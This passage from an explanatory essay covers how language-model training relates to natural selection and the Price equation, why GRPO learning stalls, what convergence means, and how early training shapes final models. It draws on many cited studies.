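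The two methods also differ when several options are equally good. The replicator equation keeps the ratio of their probabilities constant, while ordinary gradient ascent increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that mixed three patterns of behavior: refusing questions labeled with any year after 2024 (initially 80% of the mix), after 2025 (15%), or after 2026 (5%). Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 rewarded the second and third patterns equally. The trained model answered 2025 questions well but still did poorly on those labeled 2026, which it could answer only under the third pattern.

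### Learning that stalls because rewards are equal

Soubki and colleagues do not use Grafen's notions of scope and potential for selection. The translation below is inferred from his definitions and the GRPO update rule and is not a published result.

There is scope for selection if the next update is expected to change some trait of the model's answers. There is potential for selection if some answer that the model could give would gain probability once it turned up in a group. In the simple case where every answer has its own adjustable probability, three of the links then read as follows for a single prompt:

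| The sampled answers | Scope | Potential | Grafen's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earn the highest available reward | no | no | 1 |
| All earn the same reward, but a better answer exists | no | yes | 2 |
| Earn different rewards | yes | either | 3 |

Link 4 is the reverse inference. If there is neither scope nor potential, every answer is optimal, and the model as a whole is then an as-if maximizer on that prompt.

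The second row describes a model that has stopped learning below the optimum. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each earns a reward of 0.5. Another answer would earn 1, but the model gives it with a probability of one in a million. All eight rewards equal the group average, so GRPO sets their advantages to zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The better answer appears in about one group in 125,000. If every question in the hint experiment had an answer this rare, a whole run of 12,800 sampled answers would have about a 1.3% chance of including at least one.

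Finding the better answer once would not help much either. If it earned 1 and the other seven answers in its group earned 0.5, its advantage would be about 2.65. If those seven were also identical, the update rule from the table experiment, with a learning rate of 1, would raise the better answer's probability from 1 in a million to about 1.9 in a million. The advantage would be the same if the better answer earned 0.51 instead of 1, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. An answer's fitness under GRPO therefore depends on the other answers in its group as well as its own reward.

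Link 2 fits this case exactly only if we treat the eight sampled answers as the population. The model's full set of possible answers includes the better one, so its rewards have a variance of about 0.00000025. Because of this variance, learning would continue very slowly with unlimited samples, but with eight per prompt it almost always stops. The replicator equation describes the average behavior, and real runs scatter around it. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models natural gradient learning from samples as replicator motion plus random noise.

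Rewards are often simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of groups of eight that contain both kinds then depends on how often the model is right:

| Chance that an answer is correct | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The figures are the same for a model that is wrong 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the time. A prompt the model has mastered and one far too hard for it both produce almost no updates, so a trainer who sees only that the updates have stopped can't tell whether the model has mastered the prompt or can't do it at all. In Grafen's terms, a lack of scope does not distinguish Link 1 from Link 2. The trainer also has to know about potential, which depends on answers the model has not given.

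Copying hints could cause such a stall. In the hint experiment, each model answered a question eight times, with the same hint each time. A model that copied every hint would give the same answer eight times, get eight equal rewards and stop learning. If half the hints were right, its score would stay at 50%, even if working out the sums would have earned 100%. The trained models copied almost all hints, so they were probably close to this point. It is less clear whether they could have done better, because they were small and had at most 16 tokens (words or parts of words) for each answer.

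Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, as Soubki and colleagues did in a later experiment. When the rewards within each group are all equal, only the penalty changes the model, moving it back toward its starting point. A model can therefore settle where the effects of the reward and the penalty cancel out, which need not be where the reward is highest.

### Traits that settle before the reward does

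The later experiment tracked traits inside a model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were 15 of the 32,768 features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. Five were more active in the model's correct answers at the start, five were more active in its wrong answers, and five were unrelated to correctness. The researchers kept the transmission term at zero by measuring the features at one layer and training only the layers above it, so that a given text always produced the same activity at the measured layer.

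Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active. The Price estimates closely matched the measured changes (correlation 0.98). Feature activity leveled off after about three to five updates, but the model kept improving. The share of correct answers in training rose from 16% in the first three batches to 63% in the last three.

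Someone who tracked only these features would have concluded that selection had ended after the fifth update. Biologists have the same problem when a trait stays constant while fitness is still evolving. A constant trait shows only that the trait no longer covaries with fitness, so the model's answers can still differ in reward for other reasons.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with all layers trainable, which let the transmission term vary. For one feature, selection and transmission worked against each other during the first three updates. In one run, the model shifted toward answers in which the feature had originally been more active, which would have raised its average by about 0.10. But the updates also reduced the feature's activity on any given answer, which lowered the average by about 0.14. Overall, the average fell by about 0.05, even though selection favored the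 feature. New samples drawn to check the result showed the same opposition in all three runs. The direction in which an internal trait changes is therefore a poor guide to whether training selects for it.

### What happens when answers share parameters

The replicator equation assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately, but a neural network can't do this because all the answers share one set of parameters. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) proves that a natural gradient update comes as close to the replicator equation as the network allows, measured by the average squared error in the answers' relative growth rates. The paper compares this to traveling from Rome to Chicago. The shortest route is a straight line through the Earth, but a traveler on the surface has to take the nearest direction along the ground.

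The best approximation may still be poor, because its accuracy depends on what the network can represent. The theorem is also about natural gradient updates, which most training does not use.

Because a model's answers share parameters, an answer's reward does not determine its fitness. Barzdukas and colleagues give an extreme example. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The trained model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A and rewarded correct answers.

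The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. In a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on one label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. Reinforcement learning never penalized correct answers to B questions, because it included no B questions, but the fitness of those answers was close to zero. The researchers designed the model to behave this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but is not evidence that it is common.

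When answers share parameters, a sufficiently small and exact gradient step still raises the average reward over the training prompts, so the counterpart of MAX-B holds. The counterpart of MAX-D fails because training on one prompt can lower the probability of the best answer to another.

Sharing parameters across prompts can also help. Raab and colleagues point out that the replicator equation can't create anything new, because an option with a probability of zero stays at zero. In a network, learning from one prompt can make a good answer to another much more probable, even if the model has never given that answer. This may restart learning on a prompt where it has stalled. It partly fills the role of mutation, although it need not be random. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, divides each update into a part that reweights variants the model already produces and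 a part that moves the model toward new ones.

### Accounting for change without forecasting it

We need the updated model to calculate ω, and we need ω to calculate the covariance for an update, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism and say that a forecast would need a further assumption about how the model's policy evolves. Frank's *The Price equation program* (2018) makes the same point about the equation in general, that the equation constrains the possible changes in frequency but does not calculate them.

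We could work out how often the model would give the best answer after 10 or 20 units of training because we assumed the replicator equation and fixed rewards. In a neural network, each update also alters how later updates will affect the answers. A trait's correlation with reward can change during training, so traits that start out equally correlated with reward may change differently.

Even if a model's training stopped early, the Price equation can split the change in a trait between any two saved checkpoints into the part that came from giving some answers more often and the part that came from changes in the trait itself. It does not measure how much higher the reward could have gone, just as Link 3 does not measure how far a population is from its best available phenotype.

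### Frank's comparison of selection and learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to relate natural selection to a much wider range of algorithms, including ordinary gradient descent. Frank's population is a set of alternative parameter settings (or, in biology, of trait values), not a set of answers. The change in the average setting θ is

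Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The *force* f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The *metric* M determines how far the system moves in response. The *bias* b covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that some algorithms carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

The term Mf comes from the selection term of the Price equation. With a single parameter, the covariance between fitness and the parameter equals the parameter's variance times the slope of fitness against the parameter. With several parameters, M is the matrix of their variances and covariances. As the population shrinks to a single point, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient and the variance falls to zero. Gradient descent replaces the variance with a step size that the developers choose.

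This difference matters when a population lacks variation in a parameter. Suppose performance rises by 2 for each unit of parameter A and by 1 for each unit of B. If the members of a population differ in A, with a variance of 0.1, but all have the same B, selection raises the average of A by 0.2 and leaves B unchanged because there are no variants of B to select. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises A by 0.2 and also raises B by 0.1, because it calculates how changing B would affect performance and doesn't need existing variation in B.

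Frank states that the law divides change into parts and is not an empirical hypothesis. The law shows that selection and gradient descent have a common form at each step, but any sequence of steps would fit that form, including one that never got near a maximum. By contrast, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that choosing among candidates by their fitness is not equivalent to learning from the gradient of an objective, though both are valid ways to learn.

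Reinforcement learning of language models combines features of gradient descent and natural selection. It changes the parameters by gradient steps, which need no variation among parameters. But it estimates the gradient from answers the model has produced, and if those answers all receive the same reward, they provide no information about how to change the parameters. Learning can therefore stall for lack of variation among answers, just as natural selection can halt for lack of variation in a population.

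Pretraining has no comparable population. The text comes from people, and the model learns to predict it without producing rival answers that earn different rewards. Frank notes that many learning algorithms do not have frequencies built in. We could still compare the probabilities of sentences before and after a pretraining step and write a Price equation for them, but differences in reward among sampled sentences would not have caused the change.

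Pretraining does not stall the way GRPO can. When the actual next word is one the model considered very improbable, the update raises that word's score at nearly full strength, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In reinforcement learning with ordinary gradients, the average push on an answer is proportional to p. A word with a probability of one in a million therefore gets a strong push in pretraining whenever it appears in the text, while an equally improbable answer in reinforcement learning gets none until the model gives it.

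## What convergence means for a neural network and how close training comes to it

Learning can stall far below the best achievable reward, so the fact that a training run has settled does not tell us how good the result is. It may not even be clear what has settled. People who say that a run has *converged* may mean any of the following:

- The loss has stopped falling.
- The gradient of the loss has reached zero.
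- The parameters have stopped changing.
- The behavior has stopped changing, so the model responds to each input with the same probabilities as before.

In ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of data, a gradient of exactly zero leaves the parameters, and therefore the loss and the behavior, unchanged. In other cases, some of these can stay the same while others change. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the parameters but not the behavior. Behavior can also change while the average score stays the same. A classifier may correctly label 76 of 100 photographs before a round of training and a different set of 76 afterward. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that image classifiers with fairly stable accuracy vary a lot in their predictions for individual images.

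### Stationary points and minima

A *stationary point* is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero. It is a *local minimum* if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a *global minimum* if no setting at all does. Consider a model with one parameter w and the loss

L(w) = w⁴/4 + w³/3 − w²

Its gradient is w(w − 1)(w + 2), which is zero when w is 0, 1 or −2. The loss at these points is 0, about −0.42 and about −2.67. Gradient descent with small steps that starts at 0.5 settles at 1, which is only a local minimum. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, although a tiny move in either direction would lower the loss. Losses with many parameters also have *saddle points*, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

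A model at a local minimum is an as-if maximizer only if we limit its options to nearby parameter settings. A zero gradient is therefore far from enough to show that the model is a maximizer over all possible settings. Similarly, when gene frequencies in a population have stopped changing, its individuals may or may not be optimal.

### An optimum that no finite setting reaches

Sometimes there is no best setting to find. Suppose a model has to classify a single example, and it gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its loss is then log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls toward zero as w grows but never gets there. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, w changes at the rate

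dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

If w starts at 0, the solution satisfies w + e^w = t + 1. When t is large, e^w is much larger than w, so e^w is close to t. The parameter therefore grows like log t, and the loss falls like 1/t.

| Training time t | Parameter w | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

The loss and the gradient both approach zero here, and the model's behavior approaches certainty, but the parameter w never settles because a larger value would always reduce the loss. In Grafen's terms, there is always potential for selection, so Links 1 and 4 can never apply. The shortfall soon becomes negligible in this example because the loss falls quickly, which does not follow from the links.

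In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the same situation with many examples and many parameters. Their linear classifier divides two classes of points with a straight line, or with a flat surface in higher dimensions. If some line divides the training examples perfectly, no finite setting of the weights is a stationary point. The weights grow without limit, and classification depends on their direction, which determines where the line lies.

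Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually falls only like 1/log t, which is much slower. Halving that distance requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000, while the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000. The line can therefore keep moving, and new examples near it can change class, long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on the training examples.

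The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, one layer of a deep network. Experiments show something similar in whole networks. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) reports that the weights of image classifiers kept growing, roughly logarithmically, after the training loss was close to zero. In *Stuck in a What?* (2016), Lipton trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits for 200 passes through the data. All of them had stopped making training errors by the hundredth pass, but their weights kept moving through a flat region of the loss.

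### What restores a finite optimum

Inconsistent labels can give the loss a minimum at a finite setting. Suppose the example in our model has the first label 90% of the time and the second label 10% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the first label a probability of 0.9, which happens when w is log 9, or about 2.2. The loss there is about 0.33, and a larger w would raise it. Language is also inconsistent, because the same words can have many different continuations, so pretraining has a loss floor above zero, at least on new text. On a fixed set of training text, where most long passages appear only once, a large enough network could still push the loss lower by memorizing them.

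*Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, can also restore a finite optimum. In its simplest form, it amounts to adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. With a penalty of 0.005w² and consistent labels, the best value of w in our example is about 3.36. This value minimizes the loss plus the penalty. The loss alone is still 0.034 there, and a larger w would lower it. A model can therefore be exactly optimal for the quantity that training optimizes and still fall short on what its developers care about.

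Weight decay can even remove the optimum in modern networks. Many contain *normalization layers*, which rescale the network's internal signals so that multiplying certain weights by a constant doesn't change the output. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that a loss with a weight penalty then has no stationary point except where those weights are all zero. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing the output, so a smaller setting always has a lower loss. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the normalization to avoid dividing by zero. This can create stationary points, but only in extremely steep regions of the loss surface.

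### Losses that level off while gradients do not

Zhang and colleagues trained a large image classifier, ResNet-101, on the ImageNet collection of photographs for 90 passes, cutting the step size by a factor of ten after every 30. The loss leveled off within each period, as if the network had converged, but the gradient stayed well above zero and hardly changed in size. When they trained for 300 passes at a constant step size, progress stopped after about 50 passes, and again the gradient did not shrink. A small language model, Transformer-XL, gave the same result. The gradient went to zero only on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images.

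Their explanation is that the parameters keep moving around a region in which the average loss is constant, while the distribution of the parameters over time settles. They prove that the average loss eventually stops changing, but their theorem does not establish whether that loss is low. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, likewise treat endless oscillation as normal, and argue that networks whose training is more stable perform better on new data.

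Later measurements were similarly mixed. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, found that the gradient of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model hardly shrank over a million steps while the loss kept improving. The gradient grew on ImageNet and shrank on CIFAR-10. For BERT, another language model, it shrank with one of the two training algorithms tested. So the size of the gradient does not reliably show whether training is still making progress.

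### The edge of stability

A gradient can stay large because the steps are too long for the weights to settle at a minimum. Suppose the loss is 10w², whose curvature is 20. A step size of 0.09 changes w to −0.8w, so w switches sign at each step but gets closer to the minimum at zero. A step size of 0.11 changes w to −1.2w, so w moves farther away each time. Gradient descent on a parabola is unstable if the curvature is greater than 2 divided by the step size.

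In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the *sharpness* of the loss, its curvature in the most steeply curved direction. In their experiments, mostly on small image tasks, sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2 divided by the step size, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss moved up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When the researchers reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit. Training with steps small enough to avoid the limit was much slower, and one network needed 3,700 small steps to learn what it could learn in 1,000 larger ones.

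At the edge of stability, the training counterpart of MAX-B holds only over longer stretches of training, not for each update. Where training ends up also depends on the step size as well as the objective. Ahn and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting point, gradient descent cannot settle at a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size, even if that point is a global minimum and however long training runs. These results apply to gradients computed on all the training data at once. When each step uses a random portion of the data, as is usual, the step size still influences the sharpness, but Cohen and colleagues note that the sharpness does not level off at any particular value.

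### Recent measurements in language models

A language model's gradients can grow at the end of training for reasons that have little to do with distance from a minimum. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient more than doubled in size late in the run.

Defazio traces the increase to an interaction between weight decay, normalization layers and the *learning rate*, another name for the step size. In a layer followed by normalization, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, so each gradient step makes the weights slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. The two effects balance when

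(size of gradient)/(size of weights) = √(2λ/γ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and γ is the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. When it has fallen to a quarter of its peak, the ratio at which the effects balance has doubled. The actual ratio lags behind near the end, because small steps also slow the adjustment.

Defazio then reduced the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balancing ratio constant. This removed most of the increase in the gradient and gave a lower loss. Other studies also link the increase to weight decay. In *ScheduleFree+ (2026)*, the gradient more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining (2025)* reports a dramatic increase in the gradient near the end of training with an unusually high weight decay of 0.5.

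Strong weight decay can also make the loss unstable. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, trained a 187-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that the loss spiked more often as they increased the weight decay. They attribute the spikes to weight decay shrinking the weights that feed into a normalization layer, which increases the sharpness until it is too high for the step size. Halving these weights leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the sharpness in those directions.

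These studies weaken the case for using the size of the gradient to measure how far training has to go. Halving such weights also doubles their gradient, even though the model's behavior stays the same. Defazio adds that gradients computed on small portions of text are mostly noise, so they should not reach zero even near a minimum. The noise doesn't explain the earlier results of Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the gradient over the whole data set. But neither set of measurements shows how much lower the loss could go. The recent language models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, so applying the results to the largest models is an extrapolation.

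### Settling at a point that is not the best fit

Even when a network settles at a stationary point, that point may not have the lowest training loss. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) analyzes small networks that learn to predict a number from several inputs. In its main example, the true relationship is linear and the training data contain random errors. The networks have enough neurons to fit every training example exactly, including the errors.

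Training can find such a fit when there are few examples, but with many it ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution, the best linear fit to the data. The number of examples needed for this grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of inputs and does not depend on the number of neurons. Early in training, the neurons point in only a few directions, and they never regain the variety of directions needed to fit the errors.

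These networks never reach the maximum as measured by the training loss, but they do better on new data than networks that fit the errors, because the errors do not recur. The proof covers only a simple kind of network and data, but it shows that more training does not always close a gap, and that closing it is not always desirable. So we have to say whether "the objective" is the loss on the training examples or the expected loss on new ones.

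### Why developers stop while the loss is still falling

Developers of language models rarely try to reach a minimum, because there are better uses for the computing power. Pretraining takes computing power roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. As an invented example, suppose a model's loss exceeds its floor by 1/N + 1/D, where N is the size of the model and D the amount of data, in convenient units. If the available computing power limits N × D to 100, the best choice is N = 10 and D = 10, which leaves the loss 0.2 above the floor. A smaller model with N = 2 and D = 50 gets closer to the lowest loss possible for its size, but its loss is 0.52 above the floor.

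The larger model is still improving when the budget runs out. Doubling its data would reduce the gap to 0.15, but a developer with twice the budget could instead increase the model's size and data by about 41% each, which would reduce the gap to 0.14. In this example, the best plan is to stop before convergence, however large the budget.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well short of convergence. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this approach used too little data, and that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers still use their work as a reference point. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum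 (2026)*, for example, sized the models in its scaling study to be compute-optimal in Hoffmann's sense.

The rule minimizes the compute used to train a model, without counting the compute used to run it afterward. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a small model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Experimenters also go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The run by Li and colleagues used about 530, and Defazio's used about 1,700. Even Defazio's standard run had not reached the lowest loss it could, since the same network reached a lower loss on the same data with corrected weight decay.

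The learning-rate schedule makes it harder to see that a run has stopped early. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the learning rate rises briefly, then falls along a smooth curve to a tenth of its peak by a final step chosen in advance. Smaller steps reduce the noise in the parameters, which lowers the loss, but they also slow any further movement. The loss curve may therefore flatten as much because the learning rate has fallen as because the run is approaching a minimum. Loss can also level off above its minimum when the learning rate stays constant. In the ImageNet experiments, a run with a large constant learning rate leveled off at a clearly higher loss than the run in which the learning rate fell.

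Many developers also change the data during pretraining, saving more carefully selected text for the later stages. Post-training then replaces the objective. The finished model is the product of several successive objectives, each applied for a limited time. If we call it a maximizer, we have to say which objective it maximizes. The model resembles a population whose environment changes before it has adapted, except that the developers decide when the change comes.

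### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a natural limit when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because no model can be right more than 100% of the time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how models approach their limits. They described the average reward R after an amount of computing C with the curve

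R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing needed to make half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the final recipe. At that value, a model makes 90% of its total gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. Each tenfold reduction in the remaining gain takes about three times as much computing.

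The curve, fitted to the first half of a long training run, closely predicted the second half. The run took 100,000 processor-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model was tested on mathematics problems held out from the same collection as the training problems.

The ceiling A is the score that a particular training recipe would eventually reach, not the best score that the network could achieve. It was often far below 100%. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A run with the original arithmetic could have leveled off completely and still missed this improvement. Changes to the loss function, the length of the answers and the number of problems per update also raised the ceiling. So did leaving out problems on which every sampled answer earned the same reward, because the model learns nothing from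 them.

The final recipe also permanently dropped any problem that the model had answered correctly at least 90% of the time. This raised the overall ceiling because training could concentrate on harder problems, but it deliberately stopped training on the easier problems before the model had mastered them. The recipe thus favored a high average reward over maximal reward in every situation.

Most runs may end before a ceiling becomes visible. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the plateau usually appears only with far more computing than most developers have available. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 updates and found that the curve above and a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, both fitted its scores almost perfectly. When they extended the training to 350 updates, a model trained only on mathematics followed the logarithmic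 curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. As with Lenski's bacteria, two curves can match closely over the observed range even though only one has a limit.

Cheng and colleagues also found that raising a model's average score can make some good answers harder to find. On most of their mathematics tests, the trained model was right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when it had 1,024 attempts at each. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, training raised the success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. When a correct answer becomes rarer, reinforcement learning has less chance of finding and strengthening it later, so a model may settle at a lower score than it could once have reached.

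### Penalties for leaving the starting model

How far a penalty for moving away from the initial model holds the reward below its maximum depends on the penalty's strength. The usual penalty is β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. If the model could set the probability of each answer separately, the best compromise would be

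new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose that only one answer is correct, that it earns a reward of 1, and that the initial model gives it 1% of the time. A fully converged model gives it 6.9% of the time with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0.2, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. The model with β = 0.5 is exactly optimal under the penalized objective, even though it is wrong 93% of the time.

A very small penalty hardly affects the reward, but it can determine which of several equally good strategies the model uses. Suppose a model starts out using a failing strategy 60% of the time and two working strategies 30% and 10% of the time. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the fully trained model's use of the working strategies approaches 75% and 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as at the start. With no penalty, the fully trained model uses only the working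 strategy that started at 30%. Both models earn the same reward, so we cannot use the reward to tell them apart.

Khatri and colleagues used no such penalty, in line with several reports on large training runs. So whether reinforcement learning pulls a model back toward its starting point depends on the training recipe.

### Whether a loss close to its floor is enough

Someone might object that a model whose loss is close to its lowest possible value has converged in the only sense that matters. Users never see the parameters or the gradient. If the average loss can fall only slightly further, the model is nearly as good as it could be on average, even if its weights keep drifting for years.

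This is a good answer to the evidence from gradients and weights, but it requires us to know where the floor is. In pretraining, part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of language, and researchers estimate that part by extrapolating from other runs. A flat curve does not show that training has reached the floor, because a smaller step size, a corrected weight decay or more precise arithmetic has lowered losses or raised rewards that might have looked final. The floor also depends on whether we mean the lowest loss that the recipe will reach, that the network could have, or that any model could have, and each of these can be higher than the next.

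The objection also concerns an average over a particular set of inputs. That average doesn't settle what a small remaining gap permits in rare situations, and it is even less informative about inputs outside the set. In runs that used few problems per update, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on held-out problems from the training collection keep improving after scores on other tests had stopped rising. Soudry and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the training loss is almost zero but the classifier is still changing how it classifies new examples.

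## How early training shapes the final model

Many parameter settings can give a network nearly the same loss, and a training run ends at only one of them. The network's initial random weights, the order of its training data and what it happens to learn first may affect which one it reaches. *Path dependence* is the sensitivity of the final model's behavior to such details. Lenski's bacteria showed something similar in the citrate replays, where cells from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability to grow on citrate.

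In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), evhub contrasts the extremes of high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, a model's behavior outside its training situations depends heavily on the route training took, so to predict that behavior we have to work out what the model is likely to learn first and what it will build on that. If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model by any route, so we can ignore the order of events and ask which solutions training favors overall, such as simple ones.

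The term covers several things that need not go together:

- Runs that differ only in their *random seed* may end up behaving differently. The seed is the number from which a computer generates a run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data.
- A small change in the setup, such as a different type of processor, may change the result.
- *Circuits*, groups of components that together perform some task, may form early and survive to the end of training.
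- An early intervention, such as changing the first data that the model sees, may have lasting effects.

If a model's final behavior depends on chance events late in training, that behavior will vary across seeds even though early interventions have no lasting effect.

### Why early learning might or might not last

What a model learns early can last because it removes the error that would drive further learning. Suppose a model predicts ax + by, where x and y are inputs and a and b are parameters. In every training example, x and y are both 1 and the right answer is 1, so the squared error is (a + b − 1)². If a and b both start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally until each is 0.5. But if earlier training has left a at 1 and b at 0, the error is zero, so the gradient for b is also zero and the model never learns to use y. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but given a new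 input with x = 1 and y = 0, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1.

Some circuits need several parts that are useless on their own, so a model may acquire such a circuit only if it has already learned most of the parts for other purposes. If good solutions lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape, a training run that enters one will tend to stay there.

The effects of early training may also fade. A late transition may replace early circuits with better ones. One solution may be so much better than the others that every run eventually finds it. Separate valleys in the loss landscape may also be rare in networks with millions of parameters, because there are so many ways to move from one good solution to another.

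### Path dependence and early stopping

A run can converge and still depend on its history, and a run can stop early at a point that hardly depends on its history at all:

| | Much the same whatever the history | Depends on the history |
|---|---|---|
| **Converged** | The model ax + by with a second training example (x = 1, y = 0, answer 0.5), which leaves a = b = 0.5 as the only solution | The model ax + by with its original training data |
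| **Not converged** | Small language models at step 256 of 143,000, which mostly reproduce the frequencies of words | The same language models at step 2,000, which have begun to use context in different ways |

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of five training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The runs became much more alike until about step 256, as they all learned which words are common. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, even though the loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the runs finished further apart than they were before training. A falling loss therefore doesn't show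 that different runs are approaching the same model.

A converged model can depend on its history and still be an as-if maximizer on its training inputs. In that case, its history determines only what the objective does not measure, such as its prediction for an input absent from training, like x = 1 and y = 0. So a final model that varies with the random seed is not evidence that training stopped too soon.

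### When image classifiers commit to one region

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how early in training a network settles into the region where it will finish. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random data orders and image distortions. They then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two networks. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along this line, they counted the two copies as being in the same region.

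When the copies separated at the very start, the error halfway between them rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. Copies ended in the same region if they separated after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both on small images, or after 16% and 20% for two networks on ImageNet. Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on the two small-image networks with full-length training after the split, and the results were the same.

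This is good evidence that chance events early in training, not later ones, determine the region. Two networks in the same region have similar error, but they may give different answers. The regions are also not completely separate, because earlier studies found curved paths of constant loss between networks with different starting points.

### Equal scores with different generalization

A training run's test score may not show whether its history matters. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed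 on 93.1% of answers on average.

The researchers then tested sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that relied on shared words and the runs that used grammar lie in separate regions of the loss surface.

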